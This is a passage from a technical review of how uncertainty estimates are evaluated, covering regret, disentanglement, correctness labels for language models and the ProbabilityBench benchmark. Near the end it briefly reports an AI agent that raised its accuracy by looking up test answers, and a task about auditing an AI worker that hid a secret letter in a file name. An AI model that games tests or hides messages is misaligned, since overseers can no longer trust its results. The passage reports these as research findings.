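On APPA-REAL, by contrast, choosing faces by true regret reduced the test error more than random selection did, by a median of 2.8% with vote shares and 7.5% with single labels. With vote shares, ten of the fourteen methods did even better when faces were chosen by their own uncertainty estimates. With single labels, choosing by true regret worked better than choosing by the method's epistemic estimate for ten of the fourteen. High regret is therefore sometimes, but not reliably, a good reason to request a label.

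A further analysis on CIFAR-10 compared 31 ways of choosing labels for the same kind of network. Under log loss, strategies with better active-learning scores tended to produce networks with lower regret (a correlation of 0.76). The scores were only weakly correlated with how well the networks' epistemic estimates ranked their regret (0.17), so active learning mainly rewards better prediction.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found similar problems when they used estimated uncertainty to choose which examples to label in *probly*, their software library and benchmark. On two tabular datasets, most methods did worse than a plain network trained on randomly chosen examples. None beat a plain network with margin sampling, which requests labels where the two most probable classes are closest in probability. Choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing them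 by epistemic uncertainty. They suggest this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. On CIFAR-10, ensembles did clearly better than a plain network with margin sampling, but ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples already matched it, so most of their advantage came from being better predictors.

They add that the weak results for epistemic uncertainty may come from poor estimates rather than a flaw in the principle. If epistemic uncertainty means regret, the DCIC experiment counts against that explanation, because regret was calculated directly from the votes.

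### Combining the two uncertainties

A hospital might want a network to handle as many scans as possible while keeping both its average loss and its average regret, the avoidable part of that loss, within set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that, for any such pair of limits, the best rule for choosing which cases to handle uses a weighted sum of the two true uncertainties.

Write A for the aleatoric part of the risk at an input and E for the regret, so the total risk is A + E. Each limit puts a price on accepting an input. If a is the price of risk and b the price of regret, neither of them negative, the best rule accepts an input when

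a(A + E) + bE ≤ c

for some constant c. Collecting terms gives aA + (a + b)E ≤ c. Dividing by 2a + b makes the weights add up to 1:

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ, with λ = (a + b)/(2a + b)

The weight λ lies between 1/2 and 1, because regret counts towards both limits and aleatoric uncertainty towards only one. At λ = 1/2 the rule is ordinary selective prediction, and at λ = 1 it is the regret task. In the earlier example with two images, the ambiguous image has A = 1 and E = 0, and the clear one has A = 0 and E = 0.86. The hospital should reject the ambiguous image first if λ is below 0.54 and the clear one first if λ is above 0.54. The proof assumes that ties between inputs are negligible. This assumption fails for classification error, because the regret is exactly zero on most inputs.

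A method with good separate estimates of A and E could solve every task in this family. But the tasks can test whether separating A and E is worthwhile only if total risk and regret rank the inputs differently. If the two rankings match, every weighted sum in the family gives the same ranking, so a single score is enough for every task. The rankings nearly match on most of the datasets.

Risk and regret clearly differ on two of the DCIC datasets, the photographs of injured pigs' tails and the plant photographs mentioned above. Paplhám and colleagues measure how far each method is from the best possible trade-offs on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random. The median method scored 0.40 on the pigs and 0.28 on the plants. Its best weighted sum was only 4% and 9% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate, even though the researchers chose the weights on the test images. Current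 methods evidently gain little from separating the two uncertainties on these datasets, but two datasets are too few to show whether better methods would gain more.

### Correlated components

An older test of separation checks whether a method's two estimates are entangled, meaning highly correlated. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the twelve methods that give a distribution of predictions, they split the total entropy into expected entropy and mutual information. The rank correlation between the two parts was at least 0.78 for all twelve on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty in practice.

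Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true components can be strongly correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the entropy of the votes and the network's log-loss regret is 0.87. Overconfidence can produce such a correlation. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 on two images. All voters label the first image "cat", so the entropy is zero and the regret is 0.01 bits. Voters split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on the second, so the entropy is 1 bit and the regret is 2.33 bits. Accurate estimates of both components would therefore be higher for the second image. Wizgall and colleagues made the same point about regression.

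Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They estimated the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet by comparing the entropy of human labels with the networks' epistemic estimates, and found it was at most 0.45. But errors in the epistemic estimates would tend to lower that figure, so the true correlation may be higher. Paplhám and colleagues' reply is convincing for CIFAR-10, but they didn't test ImageNet, so the result there remains open.

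The true correlation also varies widely. It is only 0.22 on CIFAR-10H when regret is measured by classification error. Under log loss, it ranges from −0.16 to 0.68 across the DCIC datasets and the two kinds of training labels. No single threshold can therefore be used to conclude that two estimates are too correlated.

### Is usefulness enough?

Many researchers think evaluation should start from the task, because different tasks favour different methods. Mucsányi and colleagues write that "there is no general uncertainty", only a spectrum of tasks. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) found that no single measure was best for detecting errors, abstaining and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier found that the best way to calculate epistemic uncertainty also changes with the task. With dropout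 networks, mutual information was better than a measure based on classification error at telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.702. The error-based measure was better for choosing which examples to label in active learning, also with dropout.

If usefulness is all that matters, a hospital that wants to refer doubtful scans to a radiologist should choose the score that leads to the fewest errors on its own scans, whether or not that score measures ignorance. This is a good argument for testing on the intended task, but it doesn't justify using a convenient public benchmark instead. In Mucsányi and colleagues' comparison, the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially for nine of the thirteen tasks (a correlation of 0.5 or less).

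The objection is that if epistemic uncertainty is defined as whatever detects unfamiliar images, success at detection can't show that a method measures a learner's ignorance. One example is the Mahalanobis method, which scores an image by how far its internal representation is from those of the training classes. It was the best method at detecting corrupted ImageNet images, but it was also the only one tuned on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity. The result shows that a specialized detector works on the inputs it was built for, but it isn't evidence about ignorance in general.

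Task scores also do not always show whether the uncertainty estimate contributed anything. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive at selective prediction on ImageNet, while deep ensembles clearly beat it at detecting far-OOD images. An evaluator who used only one of these tasks could conclude that ensembles hardly justify their extra computation or that they are far superior, depending on the task.

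Some of the same criticism applies to the regret task. Its results depend on the loss and on who voted, and a prediction that is right by luck has no regret. Paplhám and colleagues accept that regret is one target among several and ask researchers to state which decision an estimate is meant to support. Regret has one advantage as a test of mutual information and posterior variance. Both are a Bayesian model's own estimates of its regret, so comparing them with actual regret tests what they are supposed to measure. Neither is derived as an estimate of a density ratio. A high AUROC is good evidence that a method detects a particular kind of unfamiliar input, but alone is weak evidence that the method's epistemic uncertainty is accurate.

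## Language models: correctness labels and known answer distributions

Selective prediction is also the standard test of uncertainty for language models. An evaluator can check an image classifier's top class against the label automatically, but a language model answers in free text, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The evaluator therefore needs a correctness label from a string metric, another model or a person.

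### From a question to an AUROC

The usual evaluation has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question with a known reference answer and keep the answer it generates.
2. Compute an uncertainty score for that answer.
3. Compare the answer with the reference and label it right or wrong.
4. Repeat this for a whole dataset and report AUROC, which here is the probability that a random right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a random wrong one.

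Most scores in step 2 belong to one of these families:

- Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the successive tokens (words or parts of words) of its answer. A low product means high uncertainty. Perplexity is a version that corrects for length.
- Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and takes the entropy over the groups.
- Stated confidence comes from asking the model how sure it is. A variant, P(true), asks whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the reply "True".
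- A probe is a small classifier that predicts the correctness label from the model's internal activations.

Suppose a model, asked ten times for the capital of France, answers "Paris" five times, "The capital is Paris" three times and "Lyon" twice. The entropy is 1.49 bits over the three wordings but 0.72 bits over the two meanings.

For step 3, many papers use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence and the fraction of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "Paris", the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If the reference is "New York", the wrong answer "New Jersey" scores 0.50. An evaluator who accepts scores above 0.3 would mark the first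 answer wrong and the second right.

### Random label errors and errors tied to length

Some label errors do little harm to a comparison of methods. Let a be the fraction of answers labelled right that really are right, b the fraction labelled wrong that really are wrong, and A the AUROC with perfect labels. Assume that, among right answers and among wrong answers, the label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Now draw one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong:

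- With probability ab, both labels are correct, and the first answer has the lower uncertainty with probability A.
- With probability a(1−b) + (1−a)b, both answers are really right or both are really wrong, and the chance is 1/2.
- With probability (1−a)(1−b), both labels are incorrect, and the chance is 1 − A.

Adding up the cases gives

measured AUROC = 1/2 + (a + b − 1)(A − 1/2)

Because the factor a + b − 1 is the same for every method, errors of this kind pull all methods' scores toward 0.5 but keep their order in expectation, provided a + b is greater than 1. For example, if a and b are both 0.9, true values of 0.85 and 0.75 become 0.78 and 0.70. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses the same cases to prove that such errors don't favour any method.

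*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a simpler formula, A(1 − 2p) + p, for labels that flip at random with probability p. It agrees with the formula above only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of answers are right and 10% of labels flip, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a true AUROC of 0.85 falls to 0.67, not the 0.78 that the simpler formula gives. The same rate of random label errors therefore lowers the measured AUROC more as models improve and wrong answers become rarer.

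Labeling errors can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores if they depend on something a score also depends on, such as answer length. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 are wrong, with short and long answers split equally within each group. One score predicts correctness independently of length and has a true AUROC of 0.80. Another is based only on length, giving long answers higher uncertainty, so its true AUROC is 0.50. The evaluator mislabels 20 right answers as wrong.

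| Score | True AUROC | Measured, 20 right answers mislabelled at random | Measured, 20 long right answers mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative score | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Both cases have the same number of errors. When all the errors fall on long answers, the useless score performs better, because most answers labelled correct are then short.

### Checking the labels by hand

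Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing eight uncertainty methods on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They told the models to answer in a brief but complete sentence, then evaluated the same uncertainty scores with seven kinds of correctness function. These included word-overlap metrics such as ROUGE-L, metrics that compare the texts' numerical representations, and language models used as judges.

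Changing only the correctness function changed the order of the methods. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity and probes varied most. Answer length alone, included as a baseline, was competitive under the word-overlap and representation metrics but came last when language models judged the answers. Sequence probability also depends on length, because it falls with every extra token.

To find out which labels to trust, they had four people judge each of 450 answers by one model, 150 from each of three datasets. Two language-model judges agreed best with the people. One was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted with the question, reference and answer. The other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores extra words in the answer came next. Most other metrics agreed poorly with people, and their agreement depended heavily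 on the threshold for counting an answer as right. The best threshold varied between datasets.

This is good evidence for using judges on short factual questions. However, the annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so their verdicts don't reveal mistakes in the references. Santilli and colleagues also warn that a judge's errors may be correlated with an uncertainty score if the same language model produces both. Stated confidence might have a similar problem if the style of an answer affects a judge's verdict. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

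### Picking the label that suits a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues examined how much better a method can look when a researcher chooses the correctness function that favours it most. They counted how often each method ranked in the top three across question-answering experiments, and compared the results under the most favourable correctness function and settings with a baseline that averaged over several judges.

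| Score | Share in top three, average of judges | Share in top three, most favourable function |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, corrected for length | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sequence probability (G-NLL) | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Answer length | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| P(true) | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Least probable token | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity | 0.13 | 0.44 |

With a favourable function, answer length ranked in the top three as often as length-corrected semantic entropy did under the reference. Perplexity's share of top-three rankings more than tripled. A researcher could get such results without meaning to mislead, because published papers use many different functions and thresholds.

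Answer length also did fairly well after averaging over judges, unlike in Santilli and colleagues' results. These models may write longer answers when they are wrong, or the judges may share a bias against long answers. Averaging can't distinguish these explanations because it removes only the errors on which the judges differ.

With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's estimated performance could reach 0.04, as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges with different prompts and models roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten had little further benefit.

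Ielanskyi and colleagues therefore also recommend tasks on which a program can check the answer exactly, such as code with unit tests or sentences that must satisfy stated constraints. On the constrained sentences, only the largest judges with a specially adapted prompt ranked the uncertainty methods similarly to the exact check. Judges that looked for a match with the reference made errors because a valid sentence can have a completely different meaning. Exact checks remove the labelling problem, but the best methods on code differed from the best on factual questions, so results from exactly checked tasks may not apply to other tasks.

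### Questions with several right answers

Most of these datasets have one correct answer per question. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether the scores still work when several answers are right, as with "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They needed a p* for each question, which they estimated from how often text states each answer:

1. Extract keywords from the question and search English Wikipedia for passages that contain them together with one of the valid answers.
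2. Use a language model trained on entailment to check that each passage really states the fact.
3. Divide each answer's count by the total.

For the princess question, 188 passages support Elsa and 91 support Anna, so p* is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. The researchers computed p* the same way for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and called the results MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

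They then sampled 30 answers per question from each language model, grouped them by meaning, and computed the KL divergence from p* to the resulting distribution, which is the model's log-loss regret on the question. They measured how often an uncertainty score ranks the higher-regret question in a pair above the other, where 0.5 is chance. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, where each question has one right answer. The table averages their results over six models.

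| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, ensemble of three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Probe, two layers | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Probe, linear | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

All the scores fall close to chance on MAQA\*. The ensemble goes from best on TriviaQA to worst on MAQA\*, while the linear probe goes from worst to best. Across all seven methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.78, although the differences on MAQA\* are small. The probes also had an advantage because they learned to predict regret from other questions whose p\* was known.

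The contrast was sharper in larger models. As Google's open Gemma 3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often have learned none of the correct answers and their outputs vary widely, so high entropy still goes with high regret. Large models have learned more of the answers, so their entropy increasingly reflects that a question has several correct ones.

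### Why one right answer makes the scores work

Tomov and colleagues also explain the difference mathematically. When only one answer is right, the regret is −log p(right answer). High entropy then guarantees some regret, because it limits how much probability any answer can have. With two candidate answers and an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, no answer can have a probability above 0.684, so the regret is at least 0.55 bits.

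Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, which depends on the model's average log loss being low. Suppose 80% of a model's predictions are confident, meaning they give some answer a probability of at least 0.95, and its average log loss is 0.3 nats. If a confident prediction is wrong, the correct answer had a probability of at most 0.05, so the prediction has a log loss of at least −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats. At most 10% of all predictions can therefore be confident and wrong, so at least 70 of every 80 confident predictions (87.5%) must be right.

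Both arguments fail when several answers can be right. A model that divides its probability evenly between two answers has no regret if the true distribution is also even, but 1 bit of regret if only one answer is right. As with the coin flip and the Swahili word, the prediction alone doesn't show which case applies.

The same paper argues that an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each member is certain of a different answer, so mutual information is as high as possible. If the true distribution happens to be uniform, the average prediction is perfect and the regret is zero. The argument is correct, but the average prediction is right only by luck, and Wizgall and colleagues rejected actual regret as a target because of lucky guesses like this. High uncertainty is still reasonable when the members disagree completely. The low scores in the table show that mutual information doesn't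 identify the model's actual error, but they don't show that it mismeasures epistemic uncertainty. Three different language models are also a very rough stand-in for a posterior.

Another problem is that p* is estimated from counts of how often each answer appears in text. Those frequencies are a reasonable target for a model of text, but not for someone who wants one correct name. A model that almost always answers "Elsa" gives every user a right answer, but its regret is about 1.3 bits because it hardly ever says "Anna". Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge to these frequencies with unlimited data.

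### Three versions of the same question

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) avoids this problem by accepting any valid answer. It uses 539 sets of three related questions, whose wording GPT-5 drafted and people checked. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another asks for any one of several right answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the model should ask for clarification, and any other reply counts as wrong.

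The evaluation covered 16 methods on five models, with GPT-5 as the judge. It measured the accuracy gained by rejecting the most uncertain answers, as a fraction of the gain from perfect rejection. Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. The next table shows four of the methods. Its last column pools the vague questions with the single-answer questions.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions |
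|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Semantic density combines token probabilities with how similar the sampled answers are in meaning. Every method did worse when questions were vague or had several right answers. Stated confidence ranked second of the 16 methods on single-answer questions but last on questions with several right answers, where semantic entropy rose to first.

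The decline is much smaller than the collapse that Tomov and colleagues found. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference makes sense because detecting a false answer when there are several true ones doesn't require matching the frequencies of the true ones. Goloburda and colleagues' results are more relevant to someone who only wants to avoid false answers.

### Consistent errors

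In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that the mainstream scores measure only how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are true. If a model answers "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. More samples wouldn't help, because the model would keep giving the same answer.

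One view is that uncertainty should describe the model's beliefs, so a confident model should get a low uncertainty score even when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues accept that this is useful for studying models, but argue that someone relying on a model needs to know when it is wrong. Evaluators use correctness labels, which assumes that uncertainty should be higher when the model is wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that high AUROCs don't show that consistency works, because the average hides the dangerous cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. An uncertainty score ranks 80 of the errors above every right answer, but it ranks the other 20 below every right answer because the model repeats them so consistently. The AUROC is 0.80, yet the 100 most trusted answers have an error rate of 20%, twice the overall rate.

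They propose fixing the false-alarm rate at a very low level, such as 0.1% of right answers, and reporting the share of errors caught. In this example, that share would also be 80%, so it would not reveal the problem. Evaluating the least uncertain answers separately, which they also suggest, would reveal it.

The objection is right about semantic entropy and similar scores. The bound in the previous subsections shows that consistency can be trusted only as far as the model's low average loss limits its confident errors. The claim that all mainstream methods measure consistency is less convincing. Chen and colleagues include P(true) on the grounds that it separates a model's internal states into regions of high and low confidence, but they concede that the mechanism differs. In their own comparison, the 10% of questions that semantic entropy rated most uncertain and the 10% that P(true) rated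 most uncertain overlapped by only about 15%, when chance alone would give 10%. They present this as evidence that the scores are unreliable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that both measure one underlying consistency. They acknowledge that the objection does not apply to probes trained on correctness labels, though such probes depend on the quality of those labels.

### Memos with exact probabilities

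For the simulated text tasks in ProbabilityBench, Dai and colleagues use a program that draws several hidden factors from a stated distribution and applies a fixed rule to turn them into a yes-or-no outcome. The program then writes a memo that reveals only some of the factors. The exact probability is

p*(yes | memo) = total probability of factor combinations that fit the memo and give "yes" / total probability of all combinations that fit the memo

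In the credit task, a company defaults if

cash generation + cash buffer + refinancing + R < debt service + principal due

where R is a random adjustment that no memo reveals. It is 0 with probability 0.76, −1 or 1 with probability 0.09 each, and −3 or 3 with probability 0.03 each.

Suppose a company in a steady economy has moderate cash generation (5 units), the lowest level of access to refinancing (0), a moderate debt burden with little exposure to interest rates (2), and large repayments due soon (6). It defaults if its cash buffer plus R is less than 3. At the benchmark's medium difficulty, the memo leaves out the cash buffer.

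| Cash buffer | Probability | Values of R that cause default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −3, −1, 0, 1 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.27 | −3, −1 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.25 | −3 | 0.03 |

The exact probability of default is 0.48 × 0.97 + 0.27 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.506. If a model predicts 0.80, its KL divergence from the exact distribution is 0.216 nats. The evaluator can calculate this divergence without observing whether any company defaulted.

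The memos use a fixed phrase or number format for each fact, so a reader can recover exactly the visible factors and nothing else about the outcome. The probability for the factors therefore also applies to the text. Each memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of employees. The other two tasks are predicting whether a conference accepts a paper and auditing whether an AI worker hid a secret letter in a file name.

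### Sixteen models on the same memos

Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, then asked for the probability of the outcome for new memos. Eight were generative language models and eight were "decision models", which return a probability directly instead of writing an answer. They tested each model on 900 memos per task at medium difficulty.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence on the paper reviews, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two tasks. Perplexity Decider, a decision model, was the cheapest on all three. For each task, the researchers also listed the models that no other model beat on both cost and accuracy. Ten of the fourteen entries were decision models.

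More examples didn't always help. On the paper reviews, going from no examples to 50 lowered the average KL divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 nats for Jev, a decision model, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 nats for GPT-5.6 Luna, a generative model.

The scores depend somewhat on how Dai and colleagues handled reported probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Such values can make the KL divergence infinite, so the team replaced them with 0.001 or 0.999. If the true probability is 0.765 and a model's reported probability is 0, the divergence after this adjustment is 4.7 nats, about 22 times that of the error in the credit example. A limit of 0.0001 would raise it to 6.5 nats. The adjustment affected under 3% of the reports, but nearly two thirds of those came from one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

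To get a low divergence, a model must learn the rule as well as express the right amount of uncertainty. The credit task has 78,732 combinations of factors, and 25 examples leave much of the rule undetermined. As with the Neural Testbed, the best achievable score is unknown, so ProbabilityBench can show which model's probabilities are closest to the truth, but not whether a model is as uncertain as it should be after 25 examples.

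Scoring against exact probabilities also exposes cheating that raises accuracy on ordinary labels. Dai and colleagues let an AI agent write a prediction program with access to the test answers. One program for the credit task looked up the answers and got 100% of the labels right. The same predictions had an expected accuracy of 96.1% under the exact probabilities, below the best possible predictor's 97.5%.

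### Testing the metrics themselves

Dai and colleagues knew the truth, so they could also test the tools that evaluators apply to real data. One such tool is multicalibration error, which checks calibration within many subgroups as well as overall. For each combination of subgroup and probability bin, the evaluator averages the difference between label and prediction, then weights that average by the size of the combination. The reported error is the largest absolute value among these weighted averages.

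The true probabilities have a multicalibration error of zero, but the standard estimate of that error was positive at every sample size tested, on both the paper reviews and the credit task. This has the same cause as the inflated calibration errors described earlier, and taking a maximum makes it worse. Suppose 1,000 cases with a true probability of 0.5 fall evenly into ten subgroups, and the forecaster says 0.5 every time. Each weighted difference has a standard error of 0.005, and the largest of the ten is typically about 0.009. The benchmark has around 50 subgroups and ten bins, which gives many more chances for a large error. The estimates did shrink toward the true values with more data, and they still distinguished a trained model from a forecaster who always states the base rate.

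Estimates of the Bayes error, the lowest achievable error, had a similar problem. Methods that compare each case with its nearest neighbours often gave ranges entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. Someone relying on these ranges would overestimate how hard a task is and underestimate how much a model could improve.

Dai and colleagues also checked how well a few labels per input can substitute for p* in higher-order calibration. For example, every input in a group might have a true "yes" probability of 0.5. With two labels per input, the fraction of "yes" labels would be 0 for a quarter of the inputs, 0.5 for half and 1 for a quarter. A model that predicts exactly this distribution passes the two-label check, but it predicts variation in p* that doesn't exist. This error became much smaller with up to 50 labels per input.
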